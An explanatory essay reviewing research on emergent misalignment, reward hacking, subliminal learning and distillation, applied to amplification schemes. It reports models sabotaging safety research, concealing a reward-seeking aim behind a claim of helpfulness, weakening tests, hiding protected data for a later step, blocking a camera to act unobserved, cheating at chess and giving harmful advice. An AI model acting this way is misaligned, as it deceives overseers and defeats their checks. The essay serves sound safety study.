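In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no comment on it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful replies to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. In the later GPT-4.1, the share of harmful replies reached about 50%.

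The researchers ran three controls, and none produced broad misalignment. One trained models on secure code, and another trained them to comply with harmful requests. The third used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching purposes. Because the code was the same, the researchers suspect that the intention it implied made the difference, since an assistant that slips a flaw into somebody's program is a different character from one that supplies a requested example.

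Another of their experiments is closer to distillation. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue lists of numbers, and then trained GPT-4o on 14,927 of these lists without the instruction. Each target was a short row of numbers. The trained model gave misaligned answers to questions on other subjects, especially when the questions had a similar format to the training data. Training on numbers that GPT-4o wrote when given a helpful instruction or no instruction had almost no such effect. But the numbers written under the "evil" instruction often included 666 and 911, which were a clue to that instruction.

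Betley and colleagues describe the resulting harm as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". The model suggested that one user hire a hitman to deal with her husband, and that another, who was bored, look for expired medicine to take. It's hard to think of a goal that both answers would serve, so the models in these experiments seem to have learned something more like a character than a goal.

Betley and colleagues cite a study of the networks' internals that supports this reading. It found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in the activations that training on insecure code strengthens and that then becomes active on unrelated questions. Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code experiments, gave a similar explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). He said that a chatbot simulates an assistant with a personality. An assistant that is malicious about Python code but kind about everything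 else is rare in the text the model first learned from, so training tends to produce a generally bad character. Evans added that nobody has a full explanation yet.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example.

A model that infers a character from narrow training data can also adopt that character's aims. Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless answers, about topics such as a favourite soup or composer, that together fitted only Adolf Hitler. The model then said its name was Hitler and talked about reclaiming territory for Germany, although the researchers had kept politics out of the training data. Similarly, if thousands of short answers about levees all fit an engineer who distrusts property developers,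 M may adopt that engineer's views on matters that no training question raised. This would usually help M imitate HCH, but M would be relying on its guess about the engineer.

Training on bad examples can also produce misbehaviour that appears only on certain topics. Evans described a model trained on recipes that were normal unless they included seafood, in which case they contained something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. If M were trained on answers from Amp(M) that were corrupt only when they concerned the harbour, it might pass every safety test that didn't mention the sea.

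### When training rewards cheating

Learning to cheat on one kind of task can make a model misbehave on others. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) found that training models to cheat on harmless tasks led to broader misaligned behaviour. In an experiment at Anthropic, which Evans discussed with Qureshi, a model behaved more as if it had a goal. Researchers gave the model information about reward hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where cheating worked. At about the time it learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers used it for safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. When asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that it really wanted as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful.

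A concealed aim combined with sabotage fits the idea that a model has its own goal much better than bad advice about husbands does. But a model can also write that it wants reward because cheating AIs talk that way in stories. Evans currently guesses that most of the sophisticated agency in these models works through personas, though he thinks reward hacking may show a drive for reward that isn't fully part of the assistant's persona. The training also differed from distillation on honest answers because it rewarded successful cheating.

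Training a model only on honest answers may not stop it from cheating, however. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems that each included one wrong test. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one, and it wrote one 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and removed the instruction. A model trained on these cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. A second model, trained on its honest solutions with the instruction left in place, cheated less.

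The training data still contained the model's reasoning traces. The model mentioned the tests in half of them, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the data. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had often cheated before this training, cheated less, but every model cheated more than a copy trained with the instruction.

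In this case a habit of thought spread and made cheating more likely. Several commenters suggested repeating the experiment with the reasoning removed, and one guessed that most of the increase in cheating would disappear. The researchers agreed that the test would be valuable but hadn't run it. This version of the experiment matters most for amplification because a short target never includes the reasoning.

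Alex Turner, who proposed the experiment, saw the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. In another commenter's view, training makes a written line of reasoning more likely when it leads to a right answer. But inside the network, training favours the easiest way of producing the same words, which may not be the computation that first produced them.

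The people in the tree did the planning behind "The eastern levee", so M has no earlier computation of its own for training to strengthen. Training can only strengthen whatever parts of M make those three words more likely. The aims of the people in the tree can therefore affect M only through what their answers reveal about them.

### Scoring one step at a time

Training can also remove the reward for cheating that takes several steps. MONA, which David Lindner described on AXRP, does this by having an overseer judge each step separately. Google DeepMind researchers published the method in 2025 and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

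In one setting, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that a wrong program could pass. In another, a model prepared loan applications for a later decision and learned to hide a protected detail about the applicant in its text for the later step to use. In the third, an agent in a simple grid world learned to block a camera with a box and collect extra reward while unobserved. MONA prevented all three hacks because it did not credit a step for what a later step gained from it.

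The drawback of MONA is that the agent learns a long strategy only if the overseer can see the value of its steps. Distillation has the same limit, since M learns to give the answers that Amp(M) can reach. MONA's results are good evidence that scoring steps separately removes an incentive for multi-step cheating. They don't establish what the agents were trying to achieve, and a model that already had a goal of its own could still pursue it through steps that the overseer approved.

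### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments on insecure code and cheating, a reader could usually find something suspicious in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass from one model to another without any visible sign in the data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

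Evans's explanation is that changing the teacher's animal preferences also slightly changes the numbers it generates. When the student is trained to generate those numbers, its parameters move in much the same direction as the teacher's did. The effect is strongest when the two models start from the same parameters, as successive models in amplification might.

Researchers disagreed about how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained the whole network. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced part of this pattern to the use of one learning rate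 for every size. When they used a suitable rate for each size, the smallest additions passed on the trait best.

Student models were trained on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student trained with the smallest LoRA addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose whole network was trained. With 500,000 lists, training the whole network also passed on the trait strongly, so the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, and more data strengthens it.

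Feng and colleagues also found that a penalty for moving far from the original model strengthened the effect. Other researchers have used a similar penalty to keep emergent misalignment narrow, so engineers can't rely on it to have the same result in every case. Feng and colleagues suspect that a general liking for cats is a simpler change to the network than a long list of memorised numbers, and that anything favouring simple changes therefore makes the general liking more likely.

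The students' new preferences can depend heavily on context. Nief and colleagues trained students with a standard opening instruction that told the model its name. One set of students named the wolf in 50% of answers with that instruction and in 13% without it, compared with about 9% for an untrained model.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the step ten times, so their study is the closest of these to iterated distillation. They trained a small open model to prefer owls and had it write 30,000 number lists. They filtered out any replies that weren't made only of digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then wrote the numbers for the next one. They ran three such chains and asked every model to choose an animal.

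| Model | Share of answers mentioning owls |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0% |
| First teacher, trained on owl answers | 100% |
| After one round of number training | 55.6% |
| After ten rounds | 21.1% |

After the large first drop, the trait lost only about a tenth of its strength per round on average. Without the standard opening instruction, the tenth-round models never mentioned owls, but their activations still shifted in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers on every question, and a test of behaviour alone would have missed this shift.

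These rates may not be typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because they produced plenty of usable numbers. In another chain, the teacher replied mostly in words, the filter removed nearly everything, and the trait disappeared. Each student also started from the original model. If engineers kept training the same network from round to round, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2018, the trait might fade more slowly.

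### From owls to abilities and cheating

A liking for owls is much simpler than a plan. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found that the usual method, which uses an instruction to give the teacher its trait, worked well in only one of four models. The method failed for a more complicated belief, "AI is superior to humans".

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) had more success with complex traits in *Beyond Owls*. Their teacher models had either learned the trait through training or had it added directly to their activations.

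| What the teacher did | What the student trained on | Student's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the outputs of a small neural network with random parameters | Lists of words and answers to general requests | Explained 38% of the variation | Teacher 92%, simple linear formula 27% |
| Count letters in a text | Answers to general requests | 60% correct | Teacher 95%, untrained model 27% |
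| Reply in French if the prompt contained a female name | Number lists | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0% with male names |
| Cheat at a chess game it couldn't win fairly | Number lists | Tried to cheat in 58% of games | Untrained model 11% |

As a control for the chess result, other students learned from numbers produced by an unaltered teacher or by one altered in a random direction. These students tried to cheat in at most 7% of games.

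The first result is the most surprising one about how abilities spread. The random network couldn't have appeared in the student's training data, and the teacher had needed 50,000 examples to learn it, yet the student learned part of the skill from lists of ordinary words. Dubiński and colleagues also tried adding a single well-chosen pattern to an untrained model's activations. This worked as well as the student on familiar inputs, but outside the training range it explained only 11% of the variation, compared with the student's 29%, so the student had learned more than the added pattern could reproduce.

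Planning ability might then reach M in another way. One model's skill at forecasting floods could leave traces in its answers about train times, and the next model could learn some of that skill by training on those answers. These studies didn't test planning, and this route looks limited for amplification, because the student learned the random network only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for 32 likely next tokens at each point. When it trained on the chosen words alone, it learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their content. The chess students also trained on the probabilities.

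In early rounds, a person writes Amp(M)'s target as a single answer, with no probabilities attached. The person's wording would probably remove most of the information that the helpers' word choices might carry. More of that information could reach the trained model if a model takes over the human's part, and still more if engineers train on that model's probabilities to save data.

It is also unclear whether a goal spread in the chess experiment. The student already had the goal of beating its opponent, because that was the task, but it gained a willingness to cheat. Dubiński and colleagues were interested in subliminal learning because it might spread scheming or secret loyalties, but such traits are hard to produce and measure reliably, so they tested simpler substitutes.

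### Good behaviour that generalises

If narrow training can make a model's character broadly worse, it might also make it broadly better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in their 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution about risks and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computation.

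The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and benefit, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a narrower version, all the special conversations were about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests, including some unrelated to medicine. On coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

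Another control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and it did not improve significantly. The main model's improvement therefore came from its reward, not from the conversation topics. The main model also refused more requests on the safety tests, 24% compared with 13%, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when only cases where neither model refused were counted.

They next trained the model on bad medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. Its score on one general test fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning, so the smaller drop might come from reinforcement learning in general.

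Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training had "entrenched" a good persona. A single factor accounts for 28% of the variation in safety scores across OpenAI's models, which is some evidence for a shared cause. But most pairs of tests correlate only weakly, with an average of about 0.11. The tests also measure conduct, and a model can be truthful in every conversation without considering any outcome.

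The study is still encouraging for amplification, because values taught in one field carried over to others. But the training rewarded good answers, and nobody has shown that imitating short answers has the same effect. Evans expects good behaviour to generalise much as bad behaviour does, but he said in the same interview that the two needn't be equally useful. Almost any kind of misalignment is harmful, whereas developers want a particular kind of good behaviour and need it to be extremely reliable. A model that cheats less often on impossible problems is still some way from meeting that standard.

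### Whether distillation would break up a goal

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a powerful model, produced by reinforcement learning, that may already be scheming against its developers. The developers could train a weaker model, which they trust, to imitate the powerful one on a carefully chosen set of tasks, leaving out any attempts that look suspicious. They would hope that the weaker model learns the powerful model's abilities but not its scheming.

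Redwood Research also hopes, more speculatively, that the student might learn to predict the teacher without becoming a single agent with the teacher's goal. The student would be uncertain which of many possible agents it was imitating, since they would all give the same answers on the training tasks. One might want more concrete poured, another might want more power for the city's engineers, and a third might want only to give good advice. On an unfamiliar question, the student would in effect pick one of these agents at random. Some would reveal themselves by scheming badly, and they wouldn't all follow the same plan. A predicted schemer would also have no direct control over the student's internal workings.

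This is a conjecture, and Redwood Research describes several ways it could fail. The training examples might contain sabotage too subtle to notice. Training might tend to produce scheming in any sufficiently capable model. Or the exact pattern of the teacher's answers might contain so much information about the teacher that the student ends up with a similar internal structure, even though no single answer was bad.

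The subliminal-learning results make this last possibility more likely. Redwood Research expects distillation to be cheapest when the student is the base model from which the teacher's reinforcement learning began. But hidden traits also pass most easily from teacher to student when the two share a starting point. Developers who want to avoid passing on the teacher's goals might do better with an unrelated student, though training it would cost more.

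The ten-round chains of Vo and colleagues give a little support to both sides, since the preference for owls weakened with each round on average but never disappeared. A preference can survive at a fifth of its strength, with the model occasionally naming an owl. A long-term scheme may not, because it needs many steps that all serve the same end. If M pursued such a scheme in only one answer out of five, the other four would often undo the progress. To find out, researchers would have to give a teacher a concealed goal, distil the teacher into a student on tasks where the goal doesn't affect the answers, and then test the student on tasks where it would.
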